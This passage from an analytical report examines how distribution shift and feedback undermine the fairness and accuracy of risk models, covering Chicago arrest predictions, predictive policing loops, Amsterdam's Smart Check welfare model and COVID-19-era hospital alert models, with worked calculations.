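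Montana and colleagues looked for such reordering across the whole younger cohort. They ranked its members with a model trained on the older cohort and again with one trained on the younger cohort, then compared the top quarter of each ranking. Over eight pairs of models, the two top quarters shared 53% of their members on average, compared with the 25% expected from unrelated rankings. When different methods were trained on the older cohort and used to rank that same cohort, their top quarters overlapped much more, by 65% to 98%.

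That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of social change. The methods that agreed so well were all trained on the same people, so they shared the same sampling error. Two models trained on separate samples of a single cohort would also disagree somewhat, especially if one sample was small. The averages that Neil and colleagues report imply that the younger cohort had only about 350 members. The 35-input model's AUC fell by just 0.02, so it ranked the younger cohort nearly as well as the older one. There is much stronger evidence of errors in the risk levels than in the rankings.

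### Is cohort bias separate from racial bias?

Montana and colleagues repeated the calibration test within three racial groups and concluded that cohort bias is a distinct form of bias. Their slopes were:

| | White and other | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, both cohorts together | 242 | 386 | 424 |
| Six inputs, older cohort | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Six inputs, younger cohort | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
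| Overprediction in younger cohort | 122% | 67% | 104% |
| 35 inputs, younger cohort | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The table supports part of the claim. The six-input model was well calibrated for every racial group in the older cohort but badly calibrated for every racial group in the younger cohort, so errors in a single group cannot explain the overprediction. A tool could therefore pass a check for racial differences in calibration and still overstate the risk of a whole generation.

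But a bias can be distinct from race and still affect racial groups unequally. The racial groups' slopes differed by at most 0.05 in the older cohort and by up to 0.15 in the younger one. If those estimates are accurate, social change created a racial gap in calibration, with the largest proportional error for White people and the smallest for Black people.

The order may reverse when one counts percentage points, since

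excess predicted risk = predicted risk × (1 − slope)

At a predicted risk of 30%, the excess is 16.5 points for a White person and 12 for a Black person. If the Black person's predicted risk is 45%, their excess rises to 18 points. Black people would face the larger excess in points if their predicted risks were more than 1.4 times as high as those of White people.

This distinction may also reconcile two findings from the same project. Neil and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and cohort in people's paths of arrest, while Sampson reports that arrests fell most for disadvantaged children, particularly poor Black youth. A fall from 50% to 30% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 20% to 9%, but smaller in proportion. Chance could also explain the difference between the findings. If each racial group was split between the cohorts in the same proportions as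 the whole sample, the younger cohort had only about 80 members in the "White and other" group, and a few arrests more or fewer would visibly change its slope.

Another problem is that calibration compares predictions with arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this affects four risk scores used in the United States and Britain. They calculated the scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Scores for Black people were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the scale, depending on the tool.

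They then used national surveys to estimate the offenses that had not led to arrest, from the relation

offenses = arrests / arrest rate

If the police arrest someone for 10% of one group's offenses and 5% of another's, 100 arrests correspond to 1,000 offenses in the first group and 2,000 in the second. When Zilka and colleagues matched people on offending estimated this way, the difference in scores grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of the scale. The added offenses are simulated, so the size of the increase depends on the surveys and on how the researchers assigned the offenses to people.

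The Chicago study could not have detected any racial inequality in whom the police arrest, because models that predicted arrests perfectly in every racial group would still reproduce that inequality. Montana and colleagues therefore separate cohort bias from only one form of racial bias, a racial gap in calibration to arrests.

### From Chicago's children to court defendants

The Chicago sample represents a city's children, most of whom had few or no arrests, while courts apply risk scores to people who have already been arrested. Montana and colleagues built their models for research and used them to predict up to eight years of arrests, a longer period than many real tools cover. To partly address this, they also predicted arrests at ages 22 to 24 from arrest records at ages 17 to 21, and again found cohort bias. They recommend repeating the analysis on people with arrests or convictions,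 where the error could be smaller or larger.

Distribution shift can also make a model underpredict risk. Arrests in Chicago fell steeply during the study period, but many of these trends have since leveled off or reversed. A model trained in a less violent period and used in a more violent one would underestimate risk, and the harm would fall on victims instead of defendants.

The simplest remedy is to update models more often. Many tools go 10 or 15 years without an update, and New York City used one from 2003 until 2020. That tool predicted missed court dates, so the Chicago error rates do not apply to it. But even yearly updates would leave a delay. Nobody knows whether a person will be arrested between 17 and 24 until they turn 25, so a model for today's 17-year-olds has to learn from people at least eight years older. Predicting only two years ahead would shorten the delay to about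 two years.

Montana and colleagues also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training and finding measures of the social forces that affect an entire cohort. Their attempt with neighborhood data failed, so it is unclear which measures would work. Ludwig, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) published a comment on the study in the same journal. Two of them had already argued, in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), that economists and other social scientists are key to improving the tools used to build algorithms. Measuring social change well enough for a model to use would be one such contribution.

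Without a score, judges would rely on their own sense of who is dangerous, and many formed that sense during the years of high crime. Montana and colleagues acknowledge that human decision-makers may also have cohort bias, but they did not measure it, so their results do not show whether an outdated score is worse than no score.

### When a score changes the outcome it predicts

No one acted on the Chicago predictions, so they could not affect who was arrested. A score in real use is meant to change what happens. A judge may detain a defendant with a high score, or a probation office may offer help, and either can prevent the arrest that the score predicted. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that after such interventions a model can fail a fairness test that it passed in training, even if the population has not changed.

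Imagine 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 300 would be rearrested if released. The developers trained the score on data from a time when judges released everyone. It flags 70% of those who go on to a new arrest and 20% of the others. Once the score is in use, judges still release everyone in group A, but they detain half of the flagged defendants in group B, choosing them without regard to anything else. Detention rules out a new arrest, so the records change:

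| | Group A, and group B in training | Group B after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 210 | 105 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 140 | 245 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 560 | 560 |
| Share flagged | 35% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |

Among flagged people in group B, the recorded risk is an average of two risks:

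recorded risk = share released × risk if released + share detained × risk if detained = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0 = 30%

The score flags the same people as before, so demographic parity still holds, but equalized odds and predictive parity now fail. In the earlier hospital example, the prevalence shift broke demographic parity but not equalized odds, so which fairness measures hold depends on the kind of shift.

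Of the 245 apparent false alarms in group B, 105 are people who would have been rearrested if judges had released them. An auditor who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the score had become worse at predicting rearrest in that group. Every number in the table would be the same if judges had detained nobody and a support program had prevented half of the rearrests among flagged people in group B. The auditor therefore could not tell from the table whether the group had lost liberty or received effective help.

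Updating the model on these records could make matters worse. A retrained model would estimate a 30% risk for people with this profile in group B, although their risk without detention or help is still 60%. If judges then released them, or the program dropped them, because their scores had fallen, their arrest rate would rise again. Frequent updating, the usual answer to cohort bias, therefore requires records of what officials did about each score as well as what happened afterwards.

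Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring error rates against the *counterfactual* outcome, meaning here what each person would have done if released. By that standard, the score's true and false positive rates stay at 70% and 20% in both groups. But nobody observes this outcome for detained people. In the example one can infer it, because the judges chose at random which flagged people to detain, and 105 of the 175 they released (60%) were rearrested. Real judges detain the people who worry them most, often for unrecorded reasons, so released defendants may be a poor guide to detained ones.

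Counterfactual error rates also leave out part of what matters for fairness, so an audit has to compare decisions as well as predictions. Judges detained 175 people in group B, 70 of whom would not have been rearrested, and nobody in group A. Although the score is equally accurate for both groups, its errors led to needless detention only in group B.

The effect can also make a score look better than it is. In a simulation by Mishler and Dalmasso, lenders use a score to decide on loans, and the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. One score depends on a random number unrelated to the applicants. When lenders approve more of the applicants it favors in the poorer group, more of those applicants buy homes, so the score becomes more accurate for that group.

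Another score in the simulation uses only income to make predictions, and its negative predictions are at first right equally often in both groups. With the simulation's parameters, about 55% of low-income applicants do not become homeowners. If lenders raise their approval rate for low-income applicants in the poorer group from 30% to 90%, that share falls to about 24% there. The group is better off, but the score now fails the fairness test because its negative predictions are wrong more often for this group than for the other.

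### How judges respond to scores

How much a score affects the outcome it predicts depends on whether people follow it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, and some also saw an estimated likelihood of reoffending. Seeing the estimate reduced the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones. So judges might respond differently to the same kind of score depending on a defendant's background, as in the example with groups A and B. But these cases were hypothetical, and judges may take more care with real ones.

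Stevenson and Doleac's study of real sentencing in Virginia found less effect overall. According to Zilka and colleagues, introducing a risk score changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and there was no evidence that it changed racial disparities. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* reports that judges in the same study often departed from the recommendations, particularly for young defendants, whom the score rates as high-risk but courts have traditionally treated leniently. Even so, sentences for young people became harsher relative to those for others, so an unchanged average can hide a change for one age group.

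If the Chicago result extends to defendants, an old model used while crime is falling is more likely to overstate the risk of young defendants than that of older ones. A judge who discounts the score for a 19-year-old may be correcting part of this error without knowing it.

### Patrols that create their own data

Detention and support can reduce the events a model predicts, but police patrols can increase the number of crimes recorded, because officers find crimes where they look. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the incidents those patrols discover become data for the next forecast.

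Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyze this feedback loop with a simple model of one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. Each day the officer visits one of them, with probability equal to its share of the incidents on record. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, then B should get 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%, to match patrols to crime. They prove that the officer instead ends up going to B essentially all the time.

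The arithmetic behind the proof is short. If B gets a share s of the visits, then

B's share of new discoveries = 0.11 × s / (0.11 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s))

When visits are split equally, B supplies 52.4% of new discoveries, which is the correct share. But as these discoveries enter the record, B's share of visits rises to 52.4%, and B then supplies 54.8% of new discoveries. B's share of discoveries always exceeds its share of visits, so its share of the record keeps growing. The software treats the extra discoveries that come from extra patrols as evidence of more crime. Dividing the discoveries in each neighborhood by the number of visits there would recover the correct rates of 10% and 11%.

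Even two neighborhoods with identical crime rates can end up with very different levels of patrol, because the long-run split then depends on the initial record and on luck. If the record starts with one incident in each neighborhood, every possible split is equally likely, and the officer never gathers the evidence to see that the crime rates are the same.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the officer goes. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive for this case gives the following results for the same two neighborhoods, if residents' reports reflect the true crime rates:

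| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it, and they propose correcting the rest by changing the data that enters the software. Judging by the table, the remaining distortion seems to depend heavily on the type of crime. It would be small for offenses that victims usually report, such as car theft, but could be severe for drug possession, which few people report. Reports can also introduce their own bias if residents of one neighborhood call the police more readily than residents of another.

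Ensign and colleagues describe the best-known simulation, Lum and Isaac's study of drug crime. It applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product, to police records from Oakland, California, and used health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. When crimes found by the simulated patrols were added to the data, the algorithm kept sending officers to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions diverged from the estimated pattern of drug use. PredPol uses no demographic inputs, but where neighborhoods differ by race, extra patrols lead to extra arrests of one racial group. Those arrests can then raise the risk scores of the people arrested, because courts' tools count prior arrests.

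### What happened in Los Angeles

These results come from mathematics and simulation, in which patrols find crime but never deter it. A field trial in Los Angeles found evidence of deterrence. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice program that reviews crime research, the trial compared patrols directed by an algorithm with those directed by human crime analysts in three police divisions. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, compared with those that followed the analysts.

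If patrols prevent crime, a successful forecast will look wrong because fewer crimes occur in the places it identified. This works against the runaway loop, which depends on patrols adding incidents to the record. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the offense. An officer parked on a street may deter a burglary that would have been recorded even without a patrol there. The officer may also search a passer-by and find drugs that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

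Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrests from the Los Angeles experiments to test directly for racial bias. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, they report no significant difference between the two kinds of patrol in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. They note that earlier concerns had rested on simulations. Their study uses a stronger kind of evidence because its data come from actual arrests. However, Mohler led the development of the algorithm, so he had an interest in the result.

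The comparison shows whether the algorithm produced a different racial mix of arrests from the analysts' choices. If the analysts were already sending patrols disproportionately to minority neighborhoods, an algorithm that did the same would show no difference. The trial also provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because discovered incidents need time to accumulate and influence later forecasts. It targeted burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report, and under Ensign and colleagues' formula, such reports would keep the loop weak. A field test of the case that Lum and Isaac simulated would have to follow drug arrests through repeated retraining, with an independent estimate of drug use in each neighborhood.

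## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Like the patrol software, Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on records of what officials had chosen to investigate. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. Staff found bias in testing and corrected it, but when they ran the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the bias had reversed direction.

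### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer applicants but find errors in a larger share of cases. Applicants must repay any excess benefits, and the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

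Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, which works largely by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs include earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

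The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that staff had labeled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. There was a large distribution shift from the start, because the training data described people whom officials already suspected, while the model would score everyone who applied. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

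### Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group

The city chose to measure fairness by the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the group's size, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong, which it considered more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) also gives a practical reason for the chosen measure, which is that an auditor needs to know only the group's size and which flags were wrong, and not whether unflagged people should have been flagged.

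The measure depends on how many people in the group deserve investigation, here called the prevalence:

wrongly flagged share = (people not worth investigating / group) × (wrongly flagged / people not worth investigating) = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show how this works. The last row follows from the second and third.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
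|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Implied prevalence | 47% | 60% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. On the city's measure, the gap was 29%, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. A group can therefore look better treated because officials label more of its members as suspect, whether or not those labels are correct. A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so by that measure they were treated worse.

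The implied prevalences are close to those in the training data and far above 7%. If the false positive rates stayed the same and 7% of each group deserved investigation, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch and 41% of non-Dutch applicants. On the city's measure, the non-Dutch excess would grow from 29% to 70%, but a change in prevalence alone would not affect equalized odds.

### The first trial and the reweighting

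The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

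Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too, and found the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. The Handbook describes the standard version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012. It gives each combination of group and label the weight

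weight = number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number of cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data include 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one. Staff labeled 200 of the Western group and 300 of the non-Western group as worth investigating, which is half of everyone. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 250 people labeled this way.

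| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions. Reweighting changes nobody's records or labels, but in the reweighted data, nationality carries no information about the label. If non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file, a model trained on the original data could learn to treat many addresses as suspicious partly because they are a sign of nationality. Training on the reweighted data makes this less likely. The finished model does not need an applicant's nationality as an input, because its scores already include the correction.

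The method balances labels in the training data. This does not directly equalize the city's chosen measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, so the team then had to check whether those shares were equal. They were nearly equal between Western and non-Western nationalities, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

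The correction worsened disparities that this check did not cover. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children, and it did not try to correct the difference between men and women.

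Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave a combined group, such as women with a migration background, worse off. Such a bias would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags could now lead to a real investigation. (The City of Amsterdam says the pilot began in April.) The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

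The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. According to the reporters, it was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick applications that deserved investigation. However, the city concluded in its final evaluation that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

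Both accounts can be true only if they are based on different measures of false positives. If the number of flags rose and the share that were wrong hardly changed, the number of wrongful flags must have risen too. The share could still have fallen slightly, which the city might describe as fewer false positives.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed to end the project in April 2024.

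### Why the gaps may have reversed

The best-supported explanation for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserve investigation, and that the two populations otherwise look alike. The odds of deserving investigation are then 1:1 in training and 7:93 in use, so an applicant who scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of deserving it. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people whose actual chance was above 56%. These numbers are rough, since 7% is the share whom caseworkers flagged and nobody knows how many people deserved investigation. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, after finding far more false positives relative to missed cases in the pilot.

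Raising the threshold would have been easy, but it is unclear whether this would have removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A low threshold harms one group more if many of its members score just above the threshold, as in the readmission model example. Checking whether this was true of Dutch applicants would require the individual scores.

The applicants may also have changed. The trial used applications made during the pandemic, and the pilot took place after it. The city's Handbook warns that Covid-19 changed many patterns of daily life and made older data less useful for prediction.

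However, a fall in prevalence alone is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants when 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. By the equation, its false positive rate must then have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If prevalence fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, which is the opposite of what happened. For the same rates to produce the reversal, more than 29% of non-Dutch applicants would have to deserve investigation, compared with 7% of Dutch ones. If a change in the applicants caused the reversal, a change in their inputs is the more likely explanation, for example because more Dutch people who did not deserve investigation applied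 after receiving benefits before.

Overcorrection could explain the reversal by nationality. The reweighting lowered the scores attached to traits that were common among non-Western people in past investigations and raised those attached to traits common among Western people. If nationality and suspicion were less closely linked among all applicants than among those officials had investigated, the correction would have been too strong. Overcorrection explains the gap between women and men less well, because the city did not reweight by sex. But the reweighting had already made the model less fair to full-time parents, and if most of them were women, it could have worked against women as a side effect.

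Subjective labels could produce the same pattern even if the model were not at fault. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee judges it to be wrong. If staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals, those groups would show more wrongful flags whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. The caseworkers' own flags had also looked wrong most often for these two groups. But the gender and nationality differences would both match in direction by chance one time in four, and the experts who judged the first trial had found the opposite pattern.

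The gap between women and men could also be due to chance, given the size of the pilot. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% excess would then mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. If there were no real difference between the sexes, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figures would be 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in 30. Comparing many pairs of groups will also produce a few large gaps by chance. The gap between women and men is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the model was wrongly flagging a great many people, which the low threshold makes quite possible.

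Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pace of a three-month pilot, that would have brought in about 6,400 applications and halved the margin of error. In the 10% example, chance would then produce a gap of 22% only about one time in 200.

### What the released figures can settle

European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. These totals form confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing the applicants, including by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. They cover the training and test data, the first trial and the pilot, with the model before and after reweighting.

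The matrices show that the measured gaps reversed and that the choice of fairness measure changes which group looks worse off. Each matrix divides applicants by a single trait, so the matrices cannot be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women. They also do not show which inputs drove the change or what effect another threshold would have had.

The most informative test of overcorrection would be to run the original model on the pilot applications. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the reweighting could not be the cause. But someone whom only the original model would have flagged may never have been investigated, so nobody can say whether that flag would have been wrong. The reporters' accounts conflict on how serious this problem is. According to their methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer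 Center article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside it.

The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The original gap between Western and non-Western nationalities was so wide that the discrepancies matter little to it, but they could affect the claim that reweighting had almost closed it.

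### Three verdicts on the project

In the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the city's audit office, the city's leaders argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and agreed that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. They also promised to discuss with the council how far the city could rule out bias. Only weeks later, in November, Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Even for a fair model, a pilot of 1,600 applications could hardly have provided that certainty.

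Many of the critics had objected before there were any results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs in response, including age, but continued the project. In November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop because the model might automate unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed one. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. These objections do not depend on which group the pilot treated worse, and a larger sample would not have answered them.

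The reporters judged the project a failure even though the city had followed the usual advice on responsible AI, including bias tests, outside experts and consultation with the people affected. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) concluded more cautiously that the city had failed to develop an algorithm that was "fair beyond doubt". Trouw's conclusion fits the evidence better, because the pilot gave good reason to doubt that the model was fair but did not establish how unfair it was or why.

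Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was also uneasy about stopping the pilot because it returned every application to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

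## Hospital alerts and forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported getting too many. The pause came within about four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Around the same time, a model in Pennsylvania that identifies cancer patients at high risk of dying began to flag fewer of them. Staff do not complain about this kind of failure because they do not see the missing alerts.

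### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
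|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, total alerts rose by 43%. The rise per patient was much steeper, because the hospitals had 35% fewer patients:

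change in alerts = change in patients × change in share with an alert = 0.65 × 2.19 = 1.43

Later accounts sometimes merge the rise in sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals with Michigan's decision to pause the model. Davis and colleagues, for example, describe a hospital temporarily disabling a sepsis model after its alerts rose by 43%, but that figure is the total for all 24 hospitals. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones.

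Alerts per patient rose partly because hospitals canceled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But the absence of the other patients could not have added any alerts, and it could have raised the share only to 953/6,634, or 14%, even if none of them would have triggered an alert. The 410 additional alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition had worsened. The timing fits this explanation, since alerts rose by only 13% in the first two weeks, when the hospitals lost nearly a third of their patients, and by 44% over the next three weeks, when the number of patients hardly changed.

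Like bacterial sepsis, COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and abnormal blood tests. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version of the model as a regression with fixed coefficients, so an abnormal sign added as much to the score in April 2020 as it had before the pandemic. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors include the head of the Michigan committee that shut the model off, explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. There was a covariate shift because more patients had these signs, and also an outcome shift because the signs were now weaker evidence of bacterial infection.

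The letter calls the Michigan alerts "spurious", but Wong and colleagues did not measure how many were correct. That number also depends on what counts as sepsis, because viruses can cause it too. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found viral sepsis in 28% of admissions with COVID-19. In the first months, a third of the patients with viral sepsis died. An alert for such a patient could correctly warn of danger and still be a poor reason to start antibiotics, which do not act on viruses.

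### How extra alerts can lead to missed sepsis

A hospital can become less safe even if its model catches the same share of sepsis cases as before. The example below starts from figures in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which evaluated the newer version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, and the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it.

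Now suppose COVID-19 patients without bacterial sepsis replace 1,600 of every 10,000 patients, and the model flags half of these new patients. Both numbers are invented, chosen so that alerts rise by 43%.

| | Before | With COVID-19 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial sepsis, flagged | 203 | 203 |
| Bacterial sepsis, missed | 125 | 125 |
| No bacterial sepsis, flagged | 1,199 | 1,801 |
| No bacterial sepsis, not flagged | 8,473 | 7,871 |
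| True positive rate | 62% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 19% |
| Total alerts | 1,402 | 2,004 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Staff used to handle six false alerts for each correct one and now handle nine. If they had 15 minutes per alert before and their total time has not increased, they now have 10.5 minutes per alert. Karandeep Singh, a coauthor of the study, notes in the University of Michigan IHPI news release *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

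The patients' safety depends on the alerts that staff act on:

share of sepsis cases acted on = true positive rate × share of correct alerts acted on

If staff act on 90% of correct alerts before the change and 70% after it, the share of sepsis patients who get a prompt response falls from 56% to 43%. Out of 328 patients with sepsis, 41 more would go without a prompt response, even though the model flags the same people. Nobody has published how often staff acted on correct alerts at the hospitals in the study, so the size of the harm there is unknown.

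Counting viral sepsis reverses the change in precision. If 28% of the 1,600 new patients have viral sepsis and the model flags half of them, another 224 alerts become correct and precision rises to 21%, but staff would still have 2,004 alerts to handle.

Pausing the alerts relieves the staff but also removes the 203 correct warnings. That can be the right decision if clinicians are already watching every patient closely, as they may have been in April 2020. Neither the letter nor the alert count shows how patients with sepsis fared at Michigan during the pause.

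### A cancer model that flagged too few patients

Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania use an algorithm to estimate patients' risk of dying within 180 days. It runs every Thursday for patients with upcoming appointments, using their diagnoses, laboratory results and other records from the previous six months. If the risk is above 10%, the clinician gets a prompt to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care.

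*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the algorithm's performance before March 2020 with that from June to December 2020. The data covered 237,336 appointments across both periods and the months between. The algorithm flagged 35% of appointments in the earlier period and 28% in the later one. Among patients who died within 180 days, the share it had flagged at their first appointment in the period fell from 58.8% to 42.3%.

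The patients' age, race, insurance and other illnesses had hardly changed, but the share of appointments with no laboratory tests in the preceding months had risen from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the share held remotely had risen from almost zero to 26%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without tests in the preceding months and 14.0% for those with them.

Some patients have no tests on record because they are doing well. But during the pandemic, others probably had none because they stayed away from clinics, and a model trained on earlier records would treat both groups alike. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how this problem can reinforce itself in sepsis care. An algorithm assigns a low risk because nobody has ordered the tests, and the low risk reassures the doctor, who delays ordering them.

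How much of the decline could missing tests explain? Before the pandemic, patients with tests had an average score of about 16%. If only the share without tests had changed, the average score would have fallen by

(24.1% − 17.7%) × (16 − 1.5) = 0.9 points

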